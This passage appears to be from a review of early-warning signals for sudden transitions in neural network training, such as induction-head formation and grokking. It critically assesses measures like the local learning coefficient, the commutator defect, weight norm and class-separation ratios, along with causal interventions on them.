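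That signal does come first, but identifying it relied on look-ahead. The two heads stand out in the plots because the researchers already knew which heads would become induction heads. At step 900, an observer would have had to watch 64 pairs of heads, and the future induction heads were at first composing with several first-layer heads that they later dropped. Composition may also have served another purpose, such as predicting phrases, which the model was learning at the time. Using the score as a warning would require knowing how induction works and setting a threshold on runs in which it never develops. Howe's forecasting rule, which is based on previous-token heads, takes this approach and was fixed in advance.

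### The LLC of a single head

Changes in one head may barely affect an LLC computed over the whole network, particularly when the heads together hold 16% of the parameters. George Wang, who also worked on the original study, and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with a refined LLC. To compute it for one head, they let the sampler move only that head's weights. They can also measure the loss on different data, for example to see how much a head matters for one kind of text.

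The refined LLCs of a model's parts need not add up to the LLC of the whole. For example, the loss w₁²·w₂⁴ has an LLC of ¼ at the origin. With w₂ fixed at zero, the loss is zero for every w₁, so the refined LLC of w₁ is 0, and by the same argument so is that of w₂. For the same reason, two heads that work only in combination, like the two halves of an induction circuit, could in principle have low refined LLCs early in training, when a warning would be most valuable.

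Wang and colleagues applied the method to a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers and followed how its heads specialised in different jobs during training. They also found a previously unknown circuit for predicting longer phrases. They wanted to work out which head does what, and a curve over the whole run helps with that. A warning of a transition would have to rely on the early part of the curve alone and would need separate estimates for each of the sixteen heads.

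### Which part of an induction head comes first

In the language model, previous-token heads started to form before induction heads. The order need not be the same elsewhere. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a simplified two-layer transformer that reads a list of N item-and-label pairs, then sees one of the items again and has to give its label. They proved that if the weights start at zero and each step uses the average over all possible data, training never leaves a space of 19 dimensions, however large the network is. In their experiments, only three of those 19 numbers mattered:

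- α makes each label attend to the item just before it, which is the job of a previous-token head.
- β makes the repeated item attend to the label that came with it.
- γ copies that label to the output.

When they trained only these three and held the rest at zero, the induction head formed in much the same way, and slightly faster.

They then proved that the three always pass ½ in the order γ, β, α. The time for γ grows in proportion to N, and the times for β and α grow in proportion to N². The previous-token part, α, comes last, the reverse of what happened in the language model. An untrained first layer spreads its attention over everything so far, including the preceding item, and this faint signal is enough for β to start learning. Once β and γ are in place, α receives a strong gradient and rises quickly.

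The growth of γ looks like an excellent early warning. Before the attention layers have learned anything, the network can output only γ times the average of the 2N + 1 vectors in its context. If those vectors have length one and are perpendicular, as the proof assumes, apart from the repeated item, the loss starts at 1 and is

1 − 2γ/(2N + 1) + γ²·(2N + 3)/(2N + 1)²

The loss can fall to no less than 1 − 1/(2N + 3) of its value at γ = 0, and it reaches this minimum when γ is close to 1. With 32 pairs, γ can go from zero to almost its best value while the loss falls by only 1.5%. The time between the rise in γ and the completion of the induction head also grows with the length of the list, since γ rises in a time that scales with N and the head finishes forming in a time that scales with N².

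But γ grows because averaging the context predicts better than ignoring it, whether or not an induction head forms later. With both attention layers frozen, γ would rise on the same schedule and then nothing more would happen. Alignment in linear networks has the same weakness. Every run goes through it early, so it does not distinguish the runs that later undergo a transition.

The order most likely differs because previous-token heads are useful on their own in ordinary text, where knowing the last two tokens helps to predict the next. In the simplified task, attending to the previous item is useful only as part of induction. To prove the order, Muşat and colleagues also assume that the repeated item is always the last one in the list. Still, an alarm based on previous-token attention would be early in ordinary text but almost simultaneous with the event in the simplified task.

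### A general solution that comes and goes

Some transitions remove an ability. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained a larger network, with 2.65 million parameters, on the regression task. They drew the hidden rules either from a fixed list of M rules, with M ranging from 1 to 32,768, or from an unlimited supply. A network trained on a fixed list can solve the task in two ways. It can use ridge regression, a standard method that estimates any rule from the examples, or it can memorise the M rules and weight them by how well each fits the examples. Memorising is more accurate on the training rules but less accurate on new ones.

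The networks went straight to memorising when there were few rules, and learned ridge regression and kept it when there were 362 or more. With 16 to 128 rules, they first approached ridge regression and then switched to memorising, so their error on new rules fell and later rose. An early test in this range could therefore have shown that a network generalised, even though the finished model did not.

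Carroll and colleagues explain this with the free energy formula. Ridge regression has a higher loss on the training rules than memorisation does, but a lower LLC when there are enough rules to memorise. A Bayesian learner should therefore prefer ridge regression at first and switch to memorisation as data accumulates. The LLC estimates broadly support this. The LLC of the memorising networks rose with the number of rules, and it passed that of ridge regression at about the number where the temporary solution began to appear. Unexpectedly, it stopped rising once there were more than 32 rules, which the researchers think may mean that the networks memorised incompletely.

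The researchers estimated the LLC only for fully trained networks, so their estimates can't show whether it changes before or after a transition. The formula does predict which runs should have a transition, but part of that prediction fails. It implies that a more accurate solution is always favored eventually, so every network with a finite list of rules should eventually leave ridge regression. The networks with 362 rules or more never did, so a developer using the formula would have forecast several transitions that didn't happen. These networks may have lacked the capacity or the training time, or training may differ from Bayesian learning in some way that matters here. The researchers investigated but reached no firm conclusion.

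The output trajectory did better. Carroll and colleagues ran every checkpoint of every network on the same 512 sequences and computed one set of principal components from all the outputs. The second component roughly separated ridge regression from memorising, although the method used no information about either solution. The trajectories of networks trained on intermediate numbers of rules bend towards ridge regression before turning away. All the test sequences used the same rule, which every network had trained on, so the trajectories showed the loss of a general ability without a test on new rules.

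The turn coincided with the rise in error on new rules rather than preceding it. The first two components held only 27.5% of the variance, and they came from complete runs of the whole family of networks, including those that ended at each extreme. A developer could fix the axes from earlier runs and project a new network onto them as it trained to see which solution it was heading for, but the study did not test this.

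## Signals recorded before grokking

Researchers have timed only a few transitions in training runs that form induction heads. Grokking takes so little compute to reproduce that they have timed it in hundreds of runs, and most of the quantities they tracked change before test accuracy does. These early changes are weaker evidence of a warning signal than they seem, because grokking comes long after the network has fitted its training data. Anything that changes during the fitting will therefore come before the jump in test accuracy.

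Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, measured how far memorisation precedes grokking in 180 two-layer transformers, with 20 seeds on each of nine arithmetic and group-theory tasks. A run counted as having memorised when training accuracy reached 99%, and as having grokked when accuracy on held-out examples reached 95%. All but one run grokked. Memorisation came first in all 179, and its average lead was longer than that of any internal signal in the study. Within each task, however, every run memorised at the same checkpoint, so memorisation can't predict which runs of the same task will grok sooner. To be more useful than memorisation, a signal must either be absent in runs that never grok or appear later in runs that grok later.

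### The local learning coefficient and sharpness

On grokking tasks, an LLC estimated from the training data alone tracks the loss on the test data. Cullen and colleagues showed this with 100 seeds in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They trained the networks that their formulas describe on 40% of the possible sums modulo 53, with very weak weight decay. Training accuracy reached its ceiling almost at once and stayed there. The LLC then rose to a peak and declined, while validation accuracy climbed steeply. They place the peak before the transition and note that Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob reported similar curves in 2023.

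The LLC moves with test loss and somewhat ahead of test accuracy. Test loss can fall before accuracy rises because a network that has only memorised its training data is often confidently wrong on new examples. Its loss can start to fall as soon as it becomes less confident, while most of its answers are still wrong. A signal that tracks test loss can therefore lead test accuracy without giving any earlier warning than test loss itself. The LLC's advantage is that it needs no test data.

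The size of the lead is unclear because the plotted curves are averages over all 100 seeds, and averaging can create a lead that no single run has. Suppose that in every run the LLC climbs by one unit per 1,000 epochs until the network groks, drops ten units at the same moment accuracy jumps, and then stays constant. Suppose also that the grokking epochs are normally distributed around 20,000 with a standard deviation of 2,000. No run has a lead, but the averaged LLC peaks at about epoch 17,500, because the earliest runs have begun to drop, while the averaged accuracy reaches 50% only at epoch 20,000. Finding the epochs of the LLC peak and the accuracy jump separately in each run would remove this problem.

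Cullen and colleagues also found that a higher learning rate gave a lower LLC peak and a shorter gap between memorising and generalising. The height of the peak might therefore indicate how long the gap will be. But a higher learning rate speeds up training anyway, so testing this would require comparing runs with the same settings.

Lakkapragada's 500 runs do not help establish whether the LLC changes before grokking, because they include LLC estimates only from before and after grokking, and none from the 332 runs that never generalised.

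Sharpness does as well as the LLC at anticipating grokking in the one study that plots both. Cullen and colleagues estimated the trace of the Hessian with 100 random vectors, which requires no sampler, whereas each LLC estimate took three chains of 700 steps. The two curves stayed closely aligned until the end of grokking, and both peaked before it. They separated only after training and validation accuracy had levelled off, when the LLC kept falling to a plateau and the trace started to rise. Cullen and colleagues conclude that curvature alone is an incomplete measure of complexity. That may be right, but their evidence comes from after the transition, too late to serve as a warning. Part of the agreement may come from how the LLC is estimated, since an estimate dominated by the sampler's noise is close to a rescaled trace.

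### The weight norm

The weight norm is usually said to fall at or after the jump. Golwala's evidence for this goes beyond the eight seeds that gave a mean lag of 450 steps. In every modular-arithmetic run that Golwala reports, across three operations, four moduli, three network depths and four training-set sizes, the norm fell below 75% of its step-3,000 value only after the network had grokked. The lags ranged from 200 to 2,300 steps. The pattern held even when the network took 15,800 steps to grok, so the norm was not simply falling on a schedule unrelated to grokking.

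The exception is a run on a different task, composing permutations of five objects. The network grokked at step 20,200, and the norm crossed its threshold at step 7,600, a lead of 12,600 steps. But Golwala writes that the norm moved at around step 12,500, about 7,000 steps after the class-separation ratio, and appears to have mistaken the norm's lead for the step at which it crossed its threshold. In Golwala's table, the norm crossed its threshold 2,200 steps after the ratio did, and both crossed more than 12,000 steps before grokking.

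This is a single run, but it shows that the lag does not always occur. Theories that link the delay to weight decay also require the norm to fall first. They can be consistent with the modular-arithmetic results, because the norm can shrink slowly through the plateau and then drop sharply once the network no longer relies on memorised answers. A 75% threshold may detect only the sharp drop.

In informal replications on modular addition, the norm has followed much the same curve as the LLC. A study of the LLC in grokking should plot both, since computing the norm takes about a tenth as long as one training step in Golwala's benchmark. The norm is also easy to manipulate, and a norm-based forecaster that Howe tested lost its entire lead in runs where an intervention held the norm fixed.

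### The commutator defect

The commutator defect requires only gradients. Take the current weights θ₀ and two random batches of training data, A and B. Make one gradient step on A and then one on B, and call the result θ_AB:

θ_AB = θ₀ − η·g_A(θ₀) − η·g_B(θ₀ − η·g_A(θ₀))

Here g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches and η is the step size. Then go back to θ₀, make the steps in the opposite order and call the result θ_BA. The defect is the distance between the two end points, divided by the lengths of the two steps:

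D = |θ_AB − θ_BA| / (|η·g_A| · |η·g_B|)

If the gradients were the same everywhere, the order would not matter and D would be zero. To first order in η, the gap between the end points is η²(H_B·g_A − H_A·g_B), where H_A and H_B are the Hessians on the two batches. The η² cancels in D, leaving a quantity with the scale of a curvature divided by the length of a gradient.

Because of that division, the defect can grow tenfold when the loss surface curves more sharply or when the gradients shrink, as they do once a network has fitted its training data. With a squared-error loss, the shrinking gradients alone would make the defect climb after memorisation. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the curvature shrinks along with the gradient, which partly offsets the effect. Xu describes the defect as a measure of how far the landscape has bent. A plot of the gradient length beside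 it would show how much of the rise comes from bending and how much from shrinking gradients.

Xu computes the defect for five pairs of batches every 100 to 500 steps and uses the median. Each pair requires four gradient calculations, so monitoring adds 4–20% to training computation. The baseline in the alarm rule (10 times baseline and above 20) is the median of the first three readings.

In Xu's experiments on modular arithmetic, the defect signaled grokking 600 to 1,600 steps in advance. In one run on subtraction modulo 97, the signal came at step 2,000 and grokking at step 3,600. In a much slower training regime, the signal came at about step 185,000 and grokking at about step 585,000. This is the best evidence that the signal doesn't simply appear after a fixed number of steps, since it came about 90 times later when grokking came about 160 times later.

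Xu then tested two tasks that look less like arithmetic. A network of 1.5 million parameters learned SCAN from 2,048 commands, and a network of about 150,000 parameters learned Dyck from only 50 bracket sequences. Xu reports that the alarm came before grokking in 11 of 11 SCAN runs and 15 of 15 Dyck runs. The SCAN count leaves out a twelfth run, which grokked at step 2,500 without any alarm.

The length of the lead depends heavily on the event criterion. Xu also dates some of the runs by the first step at which accuracy reached 95%, not only by 98% held for three evaluations. With the same seeds, learning rates and alarm steps, the two criteria give:

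| Task and seed | Alarm | First reaches 95% | Lead | Holds 98% | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, 42 | 200 | 600 | 400 | 2,900 | 2,700 |
| Dyck, 137 | 200 | 1,400 | 1,200 | 4,400 | 4,200 |
| Dyck, 2024 | 200 | 1,000 | 800 | 7,500 | 7,300 |
| SCAN, 42 | 700 | 3,000 | 2,300 | 6,500 | 5,800 |
| SCAN, 137 | 1,700 | 4,000 | 2,300 | 7,000 | 5,300 |
| SCAN, 2024 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 7,200 | 6,200 |

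The mean lead falls from 4,733 steps to 800 on Dyck, and from 5,767 to 2,033 on SCAN. The leads stay positive, which supports the defect as an early signal. But most of each longer lead covers a period when the network already answers 95% of the test correctly at least some of the time.

### Does the alarm date the event?

Xu proposes using the defect as a monitor. Once it spikes, generalisation should follow within a window that a fitted power law predicts. On SCAN the law is

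lead = 0.149 · t^1.18

where t is the step at which the network groks. The law can't hold for slow runs. The lead exceeds t itself once 0.149 · t^0.18 is greater than 1, which happens at about 39,000 steps, and the alarm would then have to come before training began. The slowest SCAN run grokked at step 115,000. The law gives it a lead of about 140,000 steps, against a true lead of 112,000. The Dyck law, 0.239 · t^1.132, breaks down at about 51,000 steps, and the slowest Dyck run grokked at 68,000.

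The law also can't be used to forecast grokking below that limit. A developer who knows the alarm step has to solve t − 0.149 · t^1.18 = alarm step for t, the grokking step. The left side rises to a maximum of about 2,400 when t is about 15,600, then falls, so an alarm at step 1,500 gives two solutions, grokking at about step 4,750 or at about step 29,300. In the data, two runs had an alarm at step 1,500 and grokked at steps 4,000 and 16,000.

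A simpler description of the SCAN runs is that the alarm comes at about step 1,500 regardless of what happens next. Assuming a constant alarm step of 1,500 gives predicted leads that are off by 520 steps on average, compared with about 3,000 for the power law. Without the slowest run, the average errors are 420 steps for the constant and 550 for the power law. The constant is closer in six of the 11 runs and the power law in five.

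The alarm does tend to come later in runs that grok later, but this is mostly because both depend on the learning rate, which the developer already knows. The fairer test compares runs that share a task and a learning rate. Xu's tables contain 22 such pairs. In five of them the two alarms came at the same step. In the other 17, the run with the earlier alarm grokked first in nine, which is what a coin flip would give. The three Dyck runs at a learning rate of 0.0001 came out exactly backwards:

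| Alarm step | Grokking step |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44,000 |
| 9,000 | 32,000 |
| 13,500 | 29,000 |

At a learning rate of 0.001, all three Dyck alarms came at step 200, and grokking followed at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. With a reading every 100 steps, step 200 is at most the third reading, so the alarms went off while the baseline was still being established. They probably reflect the network's initial response to its training data. On this evidence, a developer can learn very little about when a run will grok from an alarm 3% or 10% of the way through it.

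### Runs in which the defect rose and nothing followed

The remaining question is whether the defect separates runs that will grok from runs that won't. Xu reports no false positives among six control runs trained without weight decay, but this result is based on how many controls grokked, which was none, rather than how many raised an alarm. The per-run tables also leave out the one SCAN run and the one Dyck run that failed to grok with weight decay, which would have been the closest comparison.

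In modular arithmetic, the defect also met the tenfold condition for the two operations on which the models never generalised. Whether it passed the floor of 20 depends on the baseline. The alarm rule would need a much higher multiple to avoid false alarms in these runs, which would shorten the lead time.

Xu has a finer measurement that may work better. It compares how much of the gap between the two end points lies along directions in which the weights have been moving with how much would lie along random directions. On Dyck, this ratio was near 1 early on and during memorisation, rose to between 2 and 3 just before grokking, and stayed near 1 in the controls. This is the paper's most promising result for early warning, because the ratio stayed low in the plateau and in the controls. But Xu measured it at checkpoints sorted into phases such as "pre-grok", which requires knowing when the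 network grokked. Unlike the other runs, the controls also had no weight decay, so a ratio that detected weight decay would show the same pattern. Xu's experiments that amplified or suppressed the defect are more relevant to whether it causes grokking than to whether it gives early warning.

### Concentration and spectra of the weights

Whether other weight-space signals precede grokking depends on the task. Xu tracked the share of the weights' movement that lies along its first principal component. On modular arithmetic and Dyck, this share peaked and began to fall before grokking, but on SCAN it kept rising during and after grokking. Xu suggests that on SCAN the encoder, which reads the command, was still consolidating while the decoder, which writes the actions, had begun to generalise. The lead on Dyck also depends on the criterion for grokking. In the run with a 2,300-step lead, accuracy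 first reached 95% at the same step as the peak, so the lead is zero under that looser criterion.

The gap between the two largest singular values of an attention matrix measures how strongly a single direction dominates the matrix. This gap also varied in its timing, opening before grokking on modular arithmetic but well after it on Dyck and SCAN. Xu attributes the later opening to weight decay, which continued to compress the network after it had generalised.

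A third quantity, the extent to which the attention layer's query and key matrices fail to commute, fell during training with a brief stall that Xu treats as a precursor. The stall came at step 600 in all three Dyck runs, which reached 95% at steps 600, 1,000 and 1,400, and at step 1,500 in all three SCAN runs, which reached 95% between steps 2,500 and 4,000. It never came after a run reached 95%, but it came at the same step in every run of a given task, so, like memorisation, it cannot be used to predict which runs will reach 95% sooner.

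*Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) adds 12 runs, four seeds each on addition, subtraction and division modulo 97, with a checkpoint every 20 updates. An exponent fitted to the spectrum of the weights and the entropy of that spectrum both changed before accuracy did. The paper claims this order only for the 12 runs pooled, because they do not establish it within each task. It also notes that the internal changes may have a common cause in the optimisation. This caution applies to most of the signals here. If weight decay slowly reshapes the whole network, many summaries of the network will drift before accuracy jumps, so finding one more adds little.

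### Class separation in the activations

Signals read from a network's activations, the values it computes for particular inputs, are closer to what the network does than signals read from its weights. Golwala's ratio, ILDR, is the simplest of these activation signals. For each possible answer, Golwala averages the second-to-last-layer activations over held-out examples with that answer. ILDR is the mean squared distance between these averages, divided by the mean squared distance of the examples from the average for their answer.

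| Task | Runs | Grokking step | Mean lead of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication modulo 97 | 8 | 4,200 to 5,900 | 950 |
| Division modulo 97 | 1 | 9,100 | 2,900 |
| Multiplication, with 20% of the data | 1 | 15,800 | 3,400 |
| Composing permutations | 1 | 20,200 | 14,800 |

The lead was positive in all eight seeds of the main experiment, ranging from 500 to 1,300 steps. A rival signal based on a running average of the gradients was less consistent, leading by about 2,000 steps in three of those seeds and lagging by more than 4,000 in four others. Golwala attributes the longer leads to the greater algebraic difficulty of the tasks. The multiplication runs on 20% of the data suggest a simpler explanation, that the lead is longer when grokking takes longer. In a sweep over moduli, the lead was 1,800 and 2,600 steps at the two smaller moduli and 500 and 800 at the two larger ones,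 which grokked sooner. This fits the simpler explanation and contradicts Golwala's claim that the lead grows with the modulus.

Unlike the commutator defect, the ratio may partly predict the order in which runs with identical settings grok. Across the eight seeds, the rank correlation between alarm step and grokking step is 0.89. In Golwala's separate early-stopping test, with five runs of the same kind, it is about 0.2. Both samples are small and their results differ widely, so whether the ratio predicts this order remains unclear.

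A more basic limitation of the ratio as a warning is that it requires held-out examples with known answers, which could be used to measure held-out accuracy directly. Computing it on 1,000 examples takes 82 milliseconds, compared with 3.3 for a training step, so one reading every 100 steps adds about 25% to training time. All the networks in the untreated runs grokked, so there is no false-alarm rate to report alongside the lead times.

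### Frequency synchronisation

Sivasankar studied whether a network's hidden units come to share the same dominant frequency. Networks that grok modular addition represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so an increase in this sharing could mark the formation of the general solution. The method averages each unit's activation over all inputs that share an answer, which gives a profile of that unit across the possible answers. It then finds the strongest frequency in each profile. The score is the share of units that have the most common strongest frequency, adjusted so that the level expected by chance scores zero. A score of 0.50 triggers the alarm.

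For multiplication, the profile has waves only if the answers are listed in the right order. For example, the powers of 2 modulo 5 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, for exponents 0 to 3. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents, so 2 × 4 = 3 modulo 5 becomes 1 + 2 = 3 in exponents. Listing the answers by exponent, called discrete-logarithm order, turns multiplication into addition and brings out the waves. For 60 trained networks, Sivasankar read the same activations in this order, in ordinary numerical order and in random orders. The table gives the mean lead over grokking, in steps, and how many of the runs that reached the threshold showed a lead.

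| Modulus | Order of exponents | Numerical order | Random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | +2,850 (20 of 20) | −105 (9 of 20) | −645 (5 of 20) |
| 97 | +1,745 (20 of 20) | −789 (3 of 19) | −1,029 (0 of 17) |
| 113 | +890 (15 of 20) | −1,511 (0 of 19) | −1,832 (0 of 19) |

Each row uses the same network, activations and threshold, so whether the signal leads or lags depends only on the coordinates. Part of the difference comes from the fixed threshold, because untrained networks already score higher in exponent order. To check this, Sivasankar required an equal rise from each order's starting level, and exponent order still reached it first in at least 16 of 20 networks at every modulus. When the score had to stay above the threshold for 500 steps, the leads shrank to 1,960, 1,237 and 405 steps.

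This result is discouraging for early warning. An observer gets the lead only by knowing which mathematical structure the network is about to learn, and nobody knows that for a language model's next ability. The synchronisation step also predicts the timing of grokking poorly, with a rank correlation of only 0.18 between the two steps. An earlier version of the paper presented synchronisation as a causal precursor and the earliest available predictor of circuit formation. Sivasankar tested the work more rigorously than is usual in this literature and withdrew both claims, partly because memorisation also precedes grokking, so a lead alone cannot distinguish the two.

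### Agreement between attention heads

In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) looked for signals that a developer could compute continuously during training. One measure is the average similarity between the attention patterns of the heads in a layer, where 1 means identical patterns. The other is how much the heads differ in entropy, which measures how widely each head spreads its attention. Both use numbers that the network already computes, and measuring them every ten steps added about 3% to training time.

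In 50 runs on addition modulo 97, the similarity between the heads rose from about 0.93 to 0.995 around the time of grokking, then fell to about 0.88 as the heads specialised. Verma dates the rise as near grokking and does not claim that it comes first. A similarity threshold near 0.99 would also fail to distinguish grokking from collapse or forgetting. With weight decay of 10, all the heads became identical and the network failed to grok. The largest network tested, with 85 million parameters, also ended with a similarity of 1.000 without grokking. In one long run, similarity returned to about 0.99 after grokking as test accuracy fell to 46%.

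Verma compared the entropy measure with LLC estimates on 11 checkpoints of a single run. The correlation was 0.46 (95% interval −0.20 to 0.82), so the data fit anything from no relationship to a strong one. The checkpoints ran from epoch 100 to epoch 20,000, but networks in this setting grok within the first few hundred epochs, so most of the comparison covers the period after grokking and cannot show which measure changes first.

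Verma also trained a classifier on readings taken at epoch 1,000 to predict whether a run would generalise and keep that ability, never generalise, or collapse. Its AUROC on 50 new runs was 0.80, below the 0.85 that Verma had set in advance as the threshold for a predictor. Verma describes the measures as only correlational. The classifier relied most on the weight decay setting and the weight norm, which a developer can get without examining the heads.

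### What the comparison runs have in common

Two more signals were also measured in runs that failed to grok, a comparison most of the others lack. *Less is More* (2025) measures local dimension, roughly the number of directions in which nearby activation vectors spread out. In small transformers learning modular addition, the average local dimension on the training data dropped markedly in the runs that grokked. In the two runs that did not, it rose and then stayed mostly flat. Like the LLC, it needs no held-out data. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, measured synergy, the information that groups of neurons carry jointly beyond what they carry separately. They trained networks with 250 hidden neurons, using five seeds per setting. Synergy peaked early in the settings where networks later grokked,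 and stayed lower with weight decay of 10 or 50, where they never grokked. They say the idea needs more models and statistical tests.

In both studies, the failed runs had different settings from the successful ones. The two failed runs in *Less is More* had the least training data, 10% and 15% of the possible sums, and Clauw and colleagues' failed runs had the heaviest weight decay. Xu's controls had no weight decay at all. A signal that responded only to the amount of data or the weight decay would pass these tests, even though a developer already knows both settings. A more informative test would compare runs that have the same settings but differ in whether they grok. Wang and colleagues came closer to this, and their alarm still went off in 3 to 11 of the 12 runs that failed to grok, depending on the threshold. Howe's test was harder still because it used runs that had built the internal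 structure of a solution but were blocked from generalising. Those runs showed more apparent progress than the successful ones did before their jump.

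## Experiments that change the signal and watch the transition

A signal can come before a transition without helping to cause it, for example when weight decay drives both. A developer can still use such a signal as a warning as long as the training recipe stays the same. If the recipe changes, the signal and the transition may no longer occur together. When Xu trained networks without weight decay on modular arithmetic operations that they normally grok, the commutator defect accelerated about as much as it did with weight decay, but the networks did not generalise.

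To test whether a signal has a causal role, researchers change it, keep everything else the same and see whether the transition moves. This is hard because most ways of changing a signal also change something else about training.

### The commutator defect

On modular arithmetic, Xu tried to raise the defect by adding extra weight updates from step 500 onwards, when the networks had memorised their training data. These updates pointed along the line between the two end points used to calculate the defect, and were 50 to 500 times as long as an ordinary gradient step. In control runs, Xu added updates of the same length in random directions. All 27 runs grokked at about step 3,200, as usual.

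Xu then tried four interventions on SCAN and Dyck, restarting each network from the same initial weights as an undisturbed run. Two were meant to raise the defect, one with a single large push along the commutator direction and the other with repeated noise at right angles to the gradient. The other two limited movement outside the main directions the weights had taken in the undisturbed run. Projection removes the part of the gradient outside those directions, and a penalty discourages movement outside them. The table gives the approximate step at which each network grokked.

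| Intervention | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,500 to 17,500 | 2,900 |
| One large push | did not grok | 1,500 |
| Repeated noise | 8,500 | about 40% sooner |
| Projection | 28,500 | 4,500 |
| Penalty | did not grok | delayed, much like projection |

Xu reports that raising the defect sped up grokking by about 32% on SCAN and 50% on Dyck. The SCAN figure is inconsistent with Xu's baseline, the fastest undisturbed seed, which grokked at about step 9,500. Against that baseline, the speed-up is 11%. A 32% speed-up would need a baseline of about 12,500 steps. Three ordinary SCAN runs in the same paper, at the same learning rate, grokked by step 7,200, sooner than the run with added noise.

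The Dyck result is stronger, because the push led to grokking earlier than in all three ordinary runs at that learning rate, the fastest of which grokked at step 2,900. But noise worked nearly as well as a push along the commutator direction, so the benefit may come from disturbing the weights in any direction. The event criterion also matters, because ordinary Dyck runs reach 95% accuracy well before they can hold 98%. The push may therefore have helped the network settle more than it helped it learn.

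Holding back movement off the main path delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks, and Xu concludes that such movement is necessary. In the modular arithmetic experiment, Xu defined the path by the two main directions of movement for each of the four attention matrices in each of two layers, which gives 16 directions out of about 290,000. Movement off the path therefore includes every change to the embeddings, the feed-forward layers and the output layer, which makes the claim broad. When Xu removed all movement off the path, none of 12 runs grokked, but keeping 16 random directions instead also stopped grokking. A network can hardly learn anything when gradient descent can move its weights in only 16 directions. If weight decay went on shrinking all the weights, as it does by default in AdamW, the optimiser Xu used, the network may also have lost what it had memorised.

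Partial suppression looks more specific, but its control was bound to have little effect. Removing 75% of the off-path gradient delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, or 20–25%, while the same treatment with 16 random directions in place of the on-path ones shifted it by fewer than 50 steps. Those random directions hold only about 0.7% of the length of a typical gradient, so the control shrank almost the whole gradient to a quarter of its size. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, which cancels a uniform shrinkage within about 50 steps. By the same reasoning, the real intervention roughly amounts to boosting the 16 on-path directions fourfold relative to the rest.

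The delay shows that grokking is sensitive to this balance. It does not show that the loss surface has to become more curved first, because projection limits where the weights can go without changing the surface. For modular arithmetic, Xu describes the defect as a signature of the barrier between the two solutions, not a cause that anyone can manipulate directly.

### The weight norm

The idea that the weight norm controls grokking goes back to *Omnigrok* (2022), in which Ziming Liu, Eric Michaud and Max Tegmark argued that generalising solutions lie at moderate norms. In their account, a network first memorises at a high norm, and weight decay then slowly lowers the norm until test performance improves. They induced grokking on image, language and molecular data by starting training with larger weights and controlling the weight decay.

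Later measurements are consistent with a threshold. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that five networks grokked at about the same root-mean-square weight, 0.0219 ± 0.0032. A network with GELU activations reached that level 6.9 times faster than one with ReLU activations, and the two grokked at almost identical norms. But the norm was free to fall in all of these networks, so the measurements cannot show whether a network needs to reach the threshold to grok.

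Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested this by holding the weight norm constant. They trained a small network without normalisation layers on addition modulo 59. Without intervention, the norm rose during memorisation, then fell, and was about 54.6 when the network grokked. They retrained the network from the same initial weights, but from a fixed point in training after memorisation, they rescaled all the weights after every step to keep the norm at a chosen multiple of 54.6. The table gives the median grokking step over 16 seeds.

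| Held norm | Multiple of natural value | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

Networks grokked at every norm, so no particular value is necessary, but the held norm had a very large effect on the timing. If ρ is the multiple in the second column, then between 0.85 and 1.25 the results fit

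grokking step ∝ e^(7.6ρ)

Holding the norm 10% higher therefore roughly doubles the wait before grokking. The runs at a multiple of 1.00 control for the rescaling itself, and they grokked at about the same time as networks that were not rescaled.

Raising the held norm 1.5-fold, from its lowest to its highest value, lengthened the wait before the transition 19-fold at a learning rate of 0.001, while an eightfold change in learning rate altered the wait by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2. These results count against the explanation that what matters is the size of each update relative to the size of the weights. If that were so, raising the norm 1.5-fold should have about the same effect as cutting the learning rate by a third.

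Truong and colleagues had previously concluded that a high norm prevents grokking, because no run at a multiple of 1.30 grokked within 20,000 steps. When they extended training to 30,000 steps, most of the runs at that multiple grokked. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, from the same group, based its delay law partly on experiments in which freezing the norm prevented grokking, and those runs may also have been too short.

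These experiments are good evidence that the norm affects when grokking happens, but they also show that a cause of a transition can be useless for predicting it. A clamped norm stays constant until the transition. An alarm set at a norm of 54.6 would never go off in the runs held at 62.8, although all of them grokked. Howe's norm-based forecaster failed for the same reason.

Only a sustained hold on the weight norm has this effect. When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights just once, to between 0.7 and 1.3 times the natural norm, the grokking step stayed within about 15% of normal because training soon brought the norm back. Starting with smaller weights also made no lasting difference, which is in tension with *Omnigrok*'s emphasis on the initial scale.

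It is less clear whether holding the norm high does anything that weaker weight decay would not. Truong and colleagues argue that it does, because no decay setting reaches such high norms, but they tested only decay strengths from 1 to 8. In the same paper, ordinary runs with a decay of 0.3 grokked at a norm of about 63, the same norm as the clamp at a multiple of 1.15. On sparse parity, where the answer depends on a few hidden bits, they found that clamping the norm high reproduced the effect of weak decay.

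The delay also depends on the architecture. In an attention network without layer normalisation, holding the norm 15% above its natural value moved the median grokking step from 6,608 to 73,966. With layer normalisation, which cancels the effect of the preceding weights' size, holding any one group of weights high delayed grokking by a factor of about two at most. Language models usually have normalisation layers, so the delay law probably does not carry over to them in this form.

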